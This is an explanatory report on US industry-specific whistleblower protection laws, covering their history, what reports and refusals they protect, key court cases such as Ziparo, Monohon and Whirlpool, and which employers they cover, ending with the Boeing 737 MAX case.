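# Whistleblower Protection for Workers Who Report Safety Hazards, Industry by Industry, and Its Lessons for AI

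## What are sector-specific whistleblower laws, and where did they come from?

A whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, most whistleblower laws about safety are sector-specific, meaning that each protects workers in one industry who make reports about that industry's hazards or rules. Separate laws cover railways, nuclear power, aviation, trucking, pipelines and mining. These laws forbid retaliation, which means firing, demoting, suspending, threatening or otherwise harming a worker because of protected activity, the legal term for the reports, refusals and other acts that the statute covers. Congress has written these laws one at a time since 1969, usually as a short section inside a much longer safety act.

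### Employment at will and the general safety law

These laws are all exceptions to employment at will, the rule that a private employer in the United States may dismiss a worker for almost any reason, or for none, unless a law forbids that reason. The rule does not protect a worker who tells a supervisor that a machine is dangerous. Montana is the only state that requires good cause for dismissal, and only after a worker has finished a probationary period. There are other exceptions across the country. Federal law forbids firing someone for race, religion or union activity. A union contract may require just cause, and courts in many states let a worker sue over a firing that violates public policy, though what counts differs from state to state.

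In 1970, Congress gave whistleblowers some protection in nearly every private workplace by passing the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) calls the act a "statute of general application", and its section 11(c) is the general safety whistleblower law. The act also gave rise to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that sets workplace safety standards and investigates retaliation complaints under most of the laws in this field. OSHA has never had the staff to watch every workplace, so enforcement relies on workers who speak up. In 2014 there was about one inspector for every 59,000 workers, according to the law professor Emily Spieler in *Whistleblowers and Job Safety* (2014).

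The *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)* prohibits firing or discriminating against an employee for filing a complaint related to the act, starting or testifying in a proceeding, or using any right the act confers. OSHA interprets these protections broadly. According to its *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act)*, a worker may complain to a manager, OSHA or the fire department, report an injury, ask for the safety data sheet on a chemical, or talk to the news media about an unsafe condition. An employer can also be liable for punishing a worker it wrongly believes has complained. For example, if OSHA tells a plant that someone has complained about missing protective gear in the welding area, and the manager fires the plant's only welder, the welder may have a claim even if somebody else made the complaint.

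The trouble is with enforcement. The worker must complain to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days. OSHA investigates, and the statute gives the Secretary 90 days to tell the worker the result. If the Secretary finds a violation, the Secretary sues the employer in federal court. The worker cannot start that lawsuit, even though it is how a judge can order reinstatement with back pay under the statute.

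Thirty days is very little time to file a complaint, because the clock starts when the worker learns of the firing, which may be well before the worker learns the reason for it or hears that a complaint to OSHA is possible. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, gave the Senate several examples in *Testimony of David Michaels* (2014). A woman in Georgia lost her job after complaining of fatigue from chemical exposure and filed 41 days later. A driver whose tanker had a faulty gauge was soaked when it spilled, and filed one day late. OSHA could not investigate either complaint. Another worker told the Senate HELP Committee about filing on the 29th day and how hard it was to build a case while holding down a job. According to Spieler's figures, OSHA turned away 905 complaints for lateness between fiscal years 2011 and 2013. Of these, 716 had arrived within 180 days, the limit in most of the newer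 industry laws.

The lack of a private lawsuit does more damage, because it affects even workers who filed on time. If OSHA dismisses a complaint, its national office may review the file, but no judge will. If OSHA finds merit and cannot get a settlement, it refers the case to the Solicitor of Labor, the department's chief lawyer, who may decline it, and nobody can review that decision either. From 1996 to 2008 the Solicitor declined 279 cases, 56 percent of those OSHA referred for litigation, by figures that Spieler could not fully verify with the Solicitor's office. The Solicitor later accepted a larger share, taking 52 of the 69 cases referred between 2011 and early 2013. Even so, the 192 cases accepted for litigation from 2005 to 2013 came to about 2 percent of OSHA's decisions under the section. An employer who knows those odds has little reason to settle for much, and the average settlement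 in these years stayed below $9,000.

Spieler and Michaels both asked Congress in 2014 to lengthen the deadline and let workers go to court. Congress has done neither, and OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) still shows a 30-day deadline under section 11(c) and no way for workers to take their cases to court.

### From coal mines to cars

The first industry law, the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, is slightly older than section 11(c) and in some ways was stronger. President Nixon signed it on December 30, 1969, after an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia killed 78 miners on November 20, 1968. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* describes the mine laws of the previous six decades as full of loopholes or short of money. Those earlier laws had also followed disasters. Hechler's *Introduction*,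 a law review essay on the act, repeats an old adage that dead miners are "the most powerful influence in securing passage of mining legislation".

The whistleblower section came from an amendment by Senator Edward Kennedy, who argued that "miners will not speak up if they fear retaliation". The text, reproduced in MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969*, protected a miner who had notified the Secretary of the Interior or the Secretary's representative of "any alleged violation or danger". A miner had 30 days to complain, as other workers soon would under section 11(c). But a miner could also demand a public hearing and recover legal costs from the employer, and the Secretary could order reinstatement without first suing, though a court could then review the order. Congress left these additional provisions out of the general law it passed a year later.

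Judge Wilkey's 1974 opinion for a federal appeals court in *Phillips v. Interior Bd. of Mine Operations Appeals* shows how much a miner needed such a statute. Franklin Phillips drove a shuttle car in a Kentucky coal mine and had complained for months about coal dust and bad wiring. In April 1971, the water sprays that kept the dust down became clogged, and Phillips stopped to help clean them. The foreman told him to get back to hauling coal and fired him when he refused to work in the dust. Phillips's union took the case to arbitration, where the umpire upheld the firing and said he had no authority to apply the 1969 mine safety act. The regional office of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law on union activity, refused to act. That left only a claim under the act itself. An administrative law judge ruled for Phillips, but an appeals board in the Interior Department reversed,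 in part because he had complained to his foreman and a safety committee but never to the government.

The court sided with Phillips. Wilkey reasoned that telling the foreman was the first step in the mine's own procedure for getting a complaint to federal inspectors, and that a law protecting only miners who had reached the last step would protect almost nobody. Judge Robb dissented. He thought the words "Secretary or his authorized representative" plainly meant a government official, and that only Congress could widen them. His reading of the text is hard to fault. Congress did widen the law in 1977, explicitly protecting complaints to the mine operator and extending the protection from coal to every kind of mine. It also moved enforcement to a new Labor Department agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA).

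Nuclear workers gained protection in 1978 and truck drivers in 1982. During the 1970s Congress also put whistleblower sections into the main laws on air, water and toxic chemicals, most with the same 30-day filing deadline as section 11(c).

The aviation law of 2000, the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), set the pattern for most of the laws that followed. A worker must show that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision. The employer can still win with a same-action defence, by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Many later statutes adopt these burdens of proof and the accompanying complaint process, together known as the AIR21 procedure, by reference. Most of the later laws also include a kick-out right, which AIR21 lacks.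 This right lets the worker take the complaint to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided it by a set time.

Congress next protected pipeline workers, in 2002, after explosions at Bellingham, Washington in 1999 and near Carlsbad, New Mexico in 2000 killed a total of fifteen people. Over the next decade, it extended protections to workers in public transit, consumer products, food and cars. Whistleblower sections had become nearly standard by then, and Spieler told the Senate that few recent federal laws affecting the public good had passed without one.

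The table gives the main safety statutes. For the laws that OSHA enforces, the years come from OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2019). The chart gives only the year of the parent act for nuclear power and only the year Congress overhauled the protections for railways, so the table also shows when Congress first added protection for workers in those two industries.

| Industry | Statute | Year | Agency that takes complaints |
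|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, later the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act | 1969 (coal), 1977 (all mines) | Interior Department, then MSHA |
| Private employers generally | Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | 1970 | OSHA |
| Nuclear power | Energy Reorganization Act | 1974, protection added 1978 | OSHA |
| Railways | Federal Railroad Safety Act | 1970, protection added 1980, rebuilt 2007 | OSHA since 2007 |
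| Trucking | Surface Transportation Assistance Act | 1982 | OSHA |
| Aviation | AIR21 | 2000 | OSHA |
| Pipelines | Pipeline Safety Improvement Act | 2002 | OSHA |
| Public transit | National Transit Systems Security Act | 2007 | OSHA |
| Consumer products | Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act | 2008 | OSHA |
| Food | FDA Food Safety Modernization Act | 2011 | OSHA |
| Cars | Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act | 2012 | OSHA |

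### Why Congress rebuilt the railway law

Before 2007, railway workers had some protection, but those who alleged retaliation had to go through the arbitration boards that settle ordinary grievances in the industry. On August 3, 2007, Congress moved these cases to OSHA and added new rights and remedies, as OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Railroad Workers* explains. It did so through a counter-terrorism statute, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which also created the whistleblower law for public transit. Reflecting that origin, the text in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* protects reports about security as well as safety, and it directs the Department of Homeland Security to set up a channel through which anyone can report a weakness in railway security.

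The statute also protects workers who notify the railway of a work-related injury, a provision that concern about terrorism does not explain. In 2008 Congress barred railways from denying or delaying an injured worker's medical care, and from disciplining workers for asking for treatment or following a doctor's orders. These rules make sense because railways have a motive to leave injuries unrecorded. They must report injuries to the federal regulator, and whether an injury counts can depend on whether it needed medical treatment. A supervisor can therefore improve the safety record without making the track any safer, by talking a hurt worker out of seeing a doctor or opening a disciplinary case against anyone who reports a fall.

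Michaels testified that OSHA had received many whistleblower complaints against BNSF, one of the largest carriers, and had concluded that several of its personnel policies broke the railway law and dissuaded workers from reporting injuries. BNSF voluntarily agreed to revise the policies, but no court ruled on them, so the agreement does not prove a violation. The agreement also came after the 2007 reform gave workers an agency to complain to, so it cannot show how common the practice was before then. Still, BNSF probably had a real problem if it agreed to revise several policies at a regulator's request. Spieler found similar pressure well outside the railway industry, including safety "incentive" schemes that discourage reporting.

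### Reports of danger and reports of violations

Workers can report hazards or violations, and much in the later law depends on which they report. A hazard report is a report that something is dangerous, whether or not it breaks a rule, while a violation report is a report that someone has broken or is breaking a law, rule or regulation. One complaint is often both, since many safety rules exist because someone once got hurt. But a worker can also see a danger that no regulator has yet written a rule about.

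Two cases from 2026 show the difference. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Finds Railroad Retaliated Over Lightning Concerns* (2026) reports that OSHA found Union Pacific had fired a worker who raised concerns about storms and lightning. OSHA ordered the railway to pay at least $304,869, and Union Pacific is challenging the order. The railway law protects good-faith reports of a "hazardous safety or security condition", which covers lightning whether or not a safety rule mentions it. Occupational Health & Safety's *Pipeline Inspector Reinstated After Retaliation Filing* (2026) describes an inspector who lost a job for reporting safety violations. OSHA ordered the employer, a New Mexico firm, to pay more than $35,000. The pipeline statute centres on violations of federal pipeline safety law, so it helps an inspector to know which rule the company has broken.

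Good faith means an honest belief in what one reports. Some statutes also require the belief to be reasonable, so a sincere but far-fetched fear would not qualify. The law for federal employees sets another threshold. It protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a phrase that drafters of AI bills have borrowed. This standard covers warnings of serious, identifiable danger even when nobody has broken a law, but it excludes vague or minor worries.

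### How new industries fall through

OSHA enforced 14 whistleblower laws in October 2004, listed 21 in September 2012, and now lists 25 in *Statutes*. The current list includes laws on tax, antitrust and securities fraud as well as safety, but leaves out mining because MSHA handles it. These laws don't add up to general coverage, because most apply only to specific kinds of employers. The car law covers manufacturers, part suppliers and dealerships. The railway law covers Chicago's Metra commuter trains but not the city's elevated railway, whose workers rely on the transit law instead.

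A worker whose employer fits none of these descriptions can still use section 11(c), but that section covers danger to people at work. Suppose an engineer at a toy company warned in 2005 that a toy's paint could poison children. If the paint was harmless to the people making the toy, the warning had little to do with occupational safety, and the federal law on consumer products had no whistleblower section until 2008. An engineer who found a defect that endangered drivers was in much the same position until 2012, about a century after cars became a mass product.

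Such delays result from how Congress makes these laws. It usually includes whistleblower protection in a bill that regulates an industry, and it tends to pass such bills after deaths or a scandal. Lawmakers therefore have no obvious bill in which to include protection for workers in an industry that Congress has not yet regulated. Such an industry also has few rules of its own, so a statute borrowed from another industry would do little for its workers if it protected only reports of violations. None of the 25 laws on OSHA's list is specific to artificial intelligence.

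## Which reports and refusals are protected?

Whether a whistleblower law protects someone depends first on what they reported or refused to do. The Federal Railroad Safety Act distinguishes reports of violations from reports of hazards more clearly than most statutes because it covers them in separate subsections.

### Violations, hazards and "substantial and specific" dangers

Subsection (a) of the railway law is mostly about violations. In OSHA's published text, it covers an employee who gives information about conduct the employee "reasonably believes" violates a federal rule on railway safety or security. The information must go to a listed recipient, such as a regulator, a member of Congress or the employee's own supervisor. Other paragraphs cover workers who testify, report an injury, record their hours accurately or refuse to break a safety rule. The subsection applies even if the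 railway only suspects that a worker has done one of these things or is about to.

The worker does not have to name the safety rule being broken. A Union Pacific employee named Leiva reported a fight to his supervisors, and the railway later argued that he had not known of any federal law the fight might break. That argument failed because an employee needs only a reasonable belief that some railway safety rule is being broken, according to the ruling excerpted in Whistleblowers Blog's *Decisions of the DOL Administrative Review Board May 2015* (2015). This standard helps workers who know little law more than it helps an experienced inspector who has read the regulations and knows that none of them applies.

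Subsection (b)(1)(A), which protects "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition", removes that difficulty. Leiva also won under this clause. The Department of Labor's digest of the case explains that a potentially violent quarrel between an engineer and a conductor could be hazardous, since the two have to communicate to run the train. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2019) gives more ordinary examples, such as a worker who objects to crossing an unlit bridge with no side rails, and a cleaner who thinks there are bed bugs in a sleeping car. The complaint can take any form and go to anyone, and the danger does not have to be imminent.

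Civil service law protects federal employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress adopted this threshold in 1978 and kept it in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The Senate committee behind the 1978 law explained that it would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was doing too little for the environment.

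The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has heard most of these cases, developed a fuller test in the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. Chambers had told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force was short of officers and that accidents were rising on a parkway with too few patrols. The court asked how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. Chambers could point to accidents already happening on a particular road, and she won her job back in 2011. The test is harder to meet for someone who warns of a disaster that is improbable in any given year, because the likelihood and timing of the harm weigh against them even though its potential size counts in their favour.

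### How the other industry laws draw the line

The transit law, the *National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA)*, reuses most of the railway law's wording, but its hazard clause covers "reporting a hazardous safety or security condition" and omits the words "in good faith". The Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection for "Good Faith" Safety Reports* (2022) concludes that transit workers therefore appear to have broader protection than railway workers. That is the natural reading, but a transit agency could argue that the hazard has to be real because the clause doesn't mention what the worker believed.

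Most of the other industry laws focus more on reports of violations. The nuclear law protects workers who notify an employer of an alleged violation of the main nuclear statutes. It also protects other actions that further those statutes' purposes, which gives judges some room to cover safety concerns that match no particular rule.

The aviation law covers information about an actual or alleged violation of a Federal Aviation Administration order, regulation or standard, or of other federal law on aviation safety. Even a simple question can be enough. The Department of Labor's *Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century Whistleblower Digest* (2008) describes a pilot named Hirst who called a dispatcher at Southeast Airlines to ask why the maximum weight of his aircraft had gone up from 105,000 to 108,000 pounds. The airline fired him, and in 2004 an administrative law judge ruled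 the firing illegal.

The trucking law covers complaints related to a violation of a commercial vehicle safety or security rule. The car law is broader because it protects information about any motor vehicle "defect" as well as any failure to meet a federal standard. A car can meet every standard and still have a defect, so an engineer at a carmaker can often report a danger without identifying a broken rule.

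In old and heavily regulated industries, hazards and violations overlap more than they appear to. Trucking regulations, for instance, forbid running a vehicle in a condition likely to cause an accident or a breakdown, so a driver who thinks a truck is dangerous can usually say that it is also illegal. There is less overlap where the rules set precise limits and the worker thinks those limits are wrong.

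### Is an honest but unreasonable belief enough?

"Good faith" excludes lies, but for years it was less clear whether the railway law also excluded sincere mistakes that no sensible colleague would have made. The leading case involved Cody Ziparo, a CSX conductor in Watertown, New York. In early 2016, two supervisors pressed him to mark unfinished jobs as finished in the company's tracking system because their bonuses depended on the figures. Ziparo refused and told them repeatedly that the pressure was leaving him too distracted to work safely. In May he complained to CSX's ethics hotline. A month later a train damaged a switch that, by CSX's account, he had left in the wrong position, and the company fired him. CSX also found that his complaint was true and reprimanded both supervisors.

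The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought nobody could reasonably regard a conductor's own stress as a "hazardous safety or security condition", a term he read as covering only physical conditions. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, disagreed in *Ziparo v. CSX Transp., Inc.* (2021). It held that the term is not limited to physical conditions, and that a railway worker who reports a hazard need only sincerely believe that it is one.

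The Second Circuit based its argument mainly on the statute's text. Congress wrote "reasonably believes" into the subsection on violations and used a reasonable-person test for refusals to work, but it put neither into the clause on hazard reports. Every trial court in the circuit that had considered the question had nonetheless required a reasonable belief. According to OSHA's 2019 guidance, so had most courts elsewhere and the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board. The Second Circuit traced the trial courts' mistake to cases about other statutes, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report securities fraud and does contain the words "reasonably believes".

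A few weeks later, Wollman (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Monohon v. BNSF Railway Company* for the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states in the Midwest and upper South. Daniel Monohon inspected track in Iowa from a hy-rail, a pickup truck with extra steel wheels for rails. In September 2012 a manager reminded staff to wear seat belts in these trucks, after two recent collisions with trains, one of them fatal, in which neither inspector had worn a belt. Monohon said he thought the rule was unsafe because a belt could stop him from jumping clear of an oncoming train. The next day managers found him without his belt on. He admitted the lapse, fastened the belt and repeated his worry. BNSF fired him for not wearing the belt and for insubordination. The company's hearing officer had treated his discussion of the rule as part of the insubordination.

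A jury awarded Monohon $500,000, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, ruling that his report was not objectively reasonable. The appeals court restored it. BNSF had warned that a ruling for Monohon would wreck its safety rules, since a worker who disliked hard hats could refuse to wear one and then sue over the discipline. But Monohon argued against the rule while agreeing to follow it. A worker who refused to wear a hard hat would have to meet the much stricter conditions for refusals.

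Trivial complaints are a more serious worry for employers. The Second Circuit reasoned that even a mistaken report "imposes no meaningful costs on the railroad", because the company may ignore it. Wollman quoted this with approval but acknowledged that managers may spend time investigating a complaint or explaining why a condition is safe, and concluded that Congress had accepted that burden. Neither answer quite deals with the fact that any later discipline of the worker may end in a lawsuit about whether the report, however silly, played a part.

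In 2021 the Second Circuit reassured railways that a worker would still have to show some retaliatory motive. But the Supreme Court rejected such a requirement for securities whistleblowers in 2024, and the Second Circuit dropped it for railway workers too in Ziparo's second appeal, *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2025). The honest-belief rule therefore exposes employers to somewhat more liability than it did when the court adopted it.

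Employers still have some protection. They can more easily persuade a jury that a worker never held a belief if the belief makes little sense. The condition must also relate to the railway's work and be something the railway can fix, so stress from a turbulent home life does not count. In another case, a trial court rejected a claim by a worker who had reported being too tired to work safely because of sleep apnoea unrelated to the job. A lawyer also cannot add a hazard after the complaint. Ziparo's lawyers argued that the false records could themselves have caused a disaster, but the court refused to consider this theory because there was no evidence that he believed it when he complained.

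The workers' argument fits the statute's text much better, and no appeals court appears to have ruled the other way since. *Legal Update on Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA) (A/K/A OSHA Whistleblower) Claims* (Donesky, 2025), a presentation by a lawyer at a firm that defends employers, still lists the 2021 holding as the rule on good faith. However, trial courts in other circuits do not have to follow it, and it does not help workers whose statutes contain the words "reasonably believes".

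It is also unsettled whether an honest report is protected if the worker had a bad motive for making it. Suppose a conductor believes a switch is dangerous but reports it mainly to get a supervisor into trouble. The Second Circuit remarked in passing that a good-faith report must not have an "improper purpose". The Congressional Research Service points out that neither Ziparo's case nor Monohon's was decided on this point, and that some states have rejected such a requirement. Minnesota's legislature abolished a similar one in 2013, and Louisiana's supreme court refused in 2017 to consider motive under an environmental law. Their approach seems better suited to a safety statute, because the conductor's motive doesn't make a broken switch any less dangerous.

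### Complaints to the boss, and complaints that are part of the job

Most people who notice a hazard tell a supervisor first. The 1974 ruling for the coal miner Franklin Phillips protected such complaints, but the same dispute soon arose in nuclear power. The 1978 nuclear law listed protected acts, such as starting a proceeding or testifying in one, but did not mention complaints to an employer. In *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), a quality-control inspector had lost his job at a nuclear plant under construction in Texas after filing internal reports about safety problems. The Fifth Circuit held that the law protected only employees who had contacted a government body.

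Other appeals courts disagreed, for much the same reasons as in Phillips's case. Quality-control inspectors are often the first to see a fault, and a rule that protected them only after they had gone to the government would leave them unprotected if they first gave the company a chance to fix it. Congress settled the matter for nuclear workers in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which protects an employee who notifies the employer of an alleged violation. Later industry laws generally cover internal reports explicitly. For example, the aviation law covers information given to the employer, and the railway law covers information given to supervisors.

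These complaints can be informal. Ziparo and a colleague had been telling their supervisors about the problem for months, at least three days a week by the colleague's account. The trial judge counted only the May 2016 complaints, so did not consider whether CSX had retaliated before then. In 2025 the Second Circuit held that a jury could find that CSX had retaliated before Ziparo's formal complaint by creating a hostile working environment.

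If every defect report counts as whistleblowing, an inspector whose whole job is to report defects does something legally protected several times a day, and a manager may hesitate to discipline a bad inspector. This concern once led federal courts to deny protection to disclosures that federal employees made as part of their normal duties. Congress largely reversed those decisions in 2012. The law now requires extra proof of reprisal only from federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing.

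A case from Denver shows why an exclusion would do harm. *Fresquez v. BNSF Railway Co.* (Briscoe, 2022) presents the facts in the version most favourable to the worker, because the jury had believed him. Brandon Fresquez inspected track for BNSF, which ranked his managers partly on the speed of trains through their territory. A reported defect could slow trains or close a line. One manager told him that if he wanted to keep getting a paycheck, he should inspect a track again and report no defects. Fresquez later learned that the same manager had arranged for about 35 defects to be removed from the company's database. Another manager threatened to follow him around until he broke a rule and then fire him for it.

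BNSF fired Fresquez after a dispute in which he declined to measure a defect because he believed his boss meant to falsify the result. The Tenth Circuit upheld a judgment of more than $1.7 million in his favor. A law that excluded reports made as part of a worker's job would not have protected Fresquez from retaliation for the reports that made him useful to the public. Inspectors are also the employees a manager with a speed target has the most reason to silence.

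### When can a worker refuse?

Because a refusal stops work, a worker who refuses must meet stricter conditions for legal protection than one who only reports. The general rule comes from a dispute at a Whirlpool appliance plant in Ohio. Maintenance workers had to walk on a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to clear parts that had fallen from a conveyor. In June 1974 a worker fell through the screen and died. Less than two weeks later, a foreman ordered two others, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, onto the screen. When they refused, Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and gave them written reprimands.

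A Labor Department regulation under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act allowed workers to refuse in such circumstances, but Whirlpool argued that the act gave the department no power to create this right. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. The Court reasoned that Congress had passed the act to prevent deaths and that inspectors cannot always arrive in time. But the right applies only when a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury. The employer does not have to pay for work left undone, and workers who misjudge the danger can still lose their jobs.

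The railway law has similar conditions, and a worker must meet all of them. Suppose a foreman sends a signal worker up a metal mast as a thunderstorm arrives.

- **Good faith.** The worker must honestly fear the lightning, and not simply want to go home early.
- **No reasonable alternative.** If there is useful work to do on the ground until the storm passes, and the foreman would allow it, the worker should take that option.
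- **Imminent danger.** A reasonable person in the same position would have to conclude that there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A storm that is still two hours away would probably not qualify.
- **No time to fix it.** The situation must be too urgent for anyone to remove the danger without the refusal. If a quick call to the dispatcher would get the job postponed, the worker should make the call.
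- **Notice.** Where possible, the worker must tell the railway about the hazard and explain that work will stop unless the railway corrects it immediately.

An employee responsible for inspecting or repairing track and equipment may refuse to approve its use under the same conditions. This subsection protects hazard reports by security staff but gives them no right to refuse.

Workers often lose these cases. In *Tompkins v. Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co.* (2020), summarised by Justia, a carman refused to walk to another building in a rail yard in winter because he thought the conditions were unsafe. The Second Circuit required his belief to be both honest and reasonable, and ruled for the railway. A worker who meets the legal requirements for refusing may still lose. Donesky describes a CSX engineer named Hitt who refused to work during a lightning storm and lost in 2024 because he could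 not connect his refusal to the driving test that led to his dismissal.

The railway law also separately protects workers who refuse to break a safety rule. This protection is easier to claim because it requires good faith but not imminent danger. OSHA's guidance gives the example of an employee who runs an air-brake test against her manager's orders because she reasonably believes that federal law requires it. Appeals courts have split over whether such a worker must be right about the law. In *Rookaird v. BNSF Railway Company* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a railway worker need not prove that the act would actually have been illegal. The Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2014) reports that the Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view of the trucking law, holding that a driver who refuses to drive because it would break a safety rule must show an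 actual violation, not just a reasonable belief in one.

The Ninth Circuit's rule is hard to reconcile with the honest-belief rule for reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that if "good faith" never requires a reasonable belief, a railway worker could refuse an order because of a sincere but absurd idea of what the regulations require. That would undermine the approach the Second Circuit praised in 2021, in which a worker has to prove more as the disruption to the railway grows. The Eleventh Circuit avoids this result but places a heavy burden on drivers, who must decide on the spot whether a trip would be illegal and may lose their jobs if a court later disagrees.

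Truck drivers may also refuse to drive because of the danger itself. The driver must reasonably fear serious injury to themselves or the public from the vehicle's condition, and must have unsuccessfully asked the employer to correct it. The Department of Labor records a 2019 case, *Gatto v. General Utilities*, in which a driver refused to drive a truck because of past trouble with it, without inspecting it. The refusal was unreasonable because the employer had since repaired the truck, it had passed a state inspection, and other drivers had reported no problems.

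According to the Employment Law Group, the brakes on Alphonse Maddin's trailer froze, roadside help did not come, and he unhitched the trailer and drove off to avoid freezing to death. TransAm Trucking fired him, and he won his case. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, dissented, arguing that the statute protects a driver who refuses to operate a vehicle and that Maddin had operated his. The majority answered that Maddin had refused to operate his vehicle in the way his employer demanded. Gorsuch's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but it would have left Maddin to choose between his job and his life, and Congress wrote the clause to prevent that choice.

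Miners probably have the broadest right to refuse unsafe work. The 1977 mining act does not state this right, but the Senate committee that drafted the act intended it, and the commission that hears mine cases recognised it in 1980. A miner needs a good-faith, reasonable belief in a hazard and should tell the operator where possible. The danger does not have to be imminent. Phillips refused to haul coal in thick dust, which harms the lungs over years, so he would have struggled to show an "imminent danger of death or serious injury" under the railway law.

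### One worn brake under four laws

Whether a report is protected depends heavily on the law's wording, as an invented example shows. One worker operates a freight train, another a truck, a third an airliner, and a fourth a federal agency's shuttle bus. Each notices a badly worn brake and knows that the wear is within the legal limit and that no other rule forbids using the vehicle. Each still honestly expects the brake to fail soon and tells a supervisor.

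| Worker | Does the law cover the report? | Does it cover a refusal to use the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Train engineer | Yes. An honest belief in the hazard is enough in the Second and Eighth Circuits. | Only if the engineer meets all the railway conditions, including imminent danger. |
| Truck driver | Probably not, because the complaint does not relate to a violation. | Yes, if the fear of serious injury is reasonable and the employer has declined to fix the brake. |
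| Airline pilot | Probably not, because the information does not relate to a violation. | The aviation law has no clause on refusals over a hazard. |
| Federal bus driver | Yes, if the driver reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific. | Not under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers refusals to break the law. |

The truck driver's position is the oddest, because refusing to drive gives the driver a stronger claim than complaining does. The pilot has the weakest claim of the four, despite working in perhaps the most safety-conscious industry. But a truck driver or pilot who did not know the legal limit, and reasonably assumed that a brake that worn must be illegal, could claim protection for reporting a violation.

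## Who is covered, and whom may they tell?

A worker can make the kind of report a statute protects and still lose a retaliation case, either because the statute does not cover the employer or because the worker told someone the statute does not list. The rules on which employers are covered and whom workers may tell vary by industry.

### Employees, contractors and applicants

The Labor Department's rules for the railway law define "employee" to include former employees, job applicants and anyone whose employment a railway or its contractor could affect. Former employees need protection because an employer can still harm them, for instance with a bad reference. OSHA's 2019 railway guidance covers every category of employee, not only those in dangerous jobs, so a payroll clerk who notices falsified hours has the same protection as a train engineer.

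The nuclear and aviation laws use nearly the same definition. In some nuclear cases, that definition has let workers bring claims against a company that controlled their daily work without employing them. This matters on sites where the plant operator can easily have a contractor's welder sent home.

The laws differ more in which employers they bind. Railway contractors, such as repair shops, track maintenance firms and staffing agencies, may not punish their workers for reporting violations. But the railway law's subsection on hazards applies only to railways and their officers and employees. If a track contractor's employee reports a dangerous condition that breaks no rule, the contractor can fire that person without violating that law. The National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA) covers contractors for reports of both violations and hazards. Both texts date from the same 2007 act,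 so the gap may be an accident of drafting.

The nuclear law covers many employers besides power stations. According to OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, it applies to companies that hold or have applied for a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or from a state that licenses nuclear materials by agreement with the NRC. It also applies to their contractors and to many contractors of the Department of Energy. In 2021 the NRC regulated 93 commercial power reactors and about 2,200 holders of licences for nuclear materials in research, medicine and industry. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act* gives examples of covered employers, including a pharmacy that dispenses radioactive drugs, a cancer research centre and a security firm that supplies guards to a plant. The law does not cover contractors in the naval reactor programme, even when they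 are decommissioning old reactor facilities.

The statute also lists the NRC and the Department of Energy as employers, but their staff cannot use it. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and courts have held that Congress never gave that consent here. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, is an exception because its founding statute allows people to sue it. If an engineer there and an engineer at the NRC reported the same cracked pipe, only the TVA engineer could bring a claim under the nuclear law. The NRC engineer would have to rely on the separate law for federal employees.

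### Boeing and the 2020 aviation law

AIR21 originally covered air carriers and their contractors and subcontractors (OSHA, 2003), but it did not list aircraft manufacturers. A worker at a manufacturer had to argue that the company was an airline's contractor doing safety-sensitive work. That argument could succeed. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2026) describes a parts maker that counted as a contractor because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated it closely and its customers' safety depended on its compliance. But an engineer deciding whether to speak up could not be sure of being covered.

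Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and drew attention to the gap. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, had emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to recommend stopping the production line, because he thought exhausted workers were making too many mistakes. His warning was about a different problem from the flight-control software that investigators mainly blamed for the crashes. A House committee found more direct evidence of pressure on the people who checked the design. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure.

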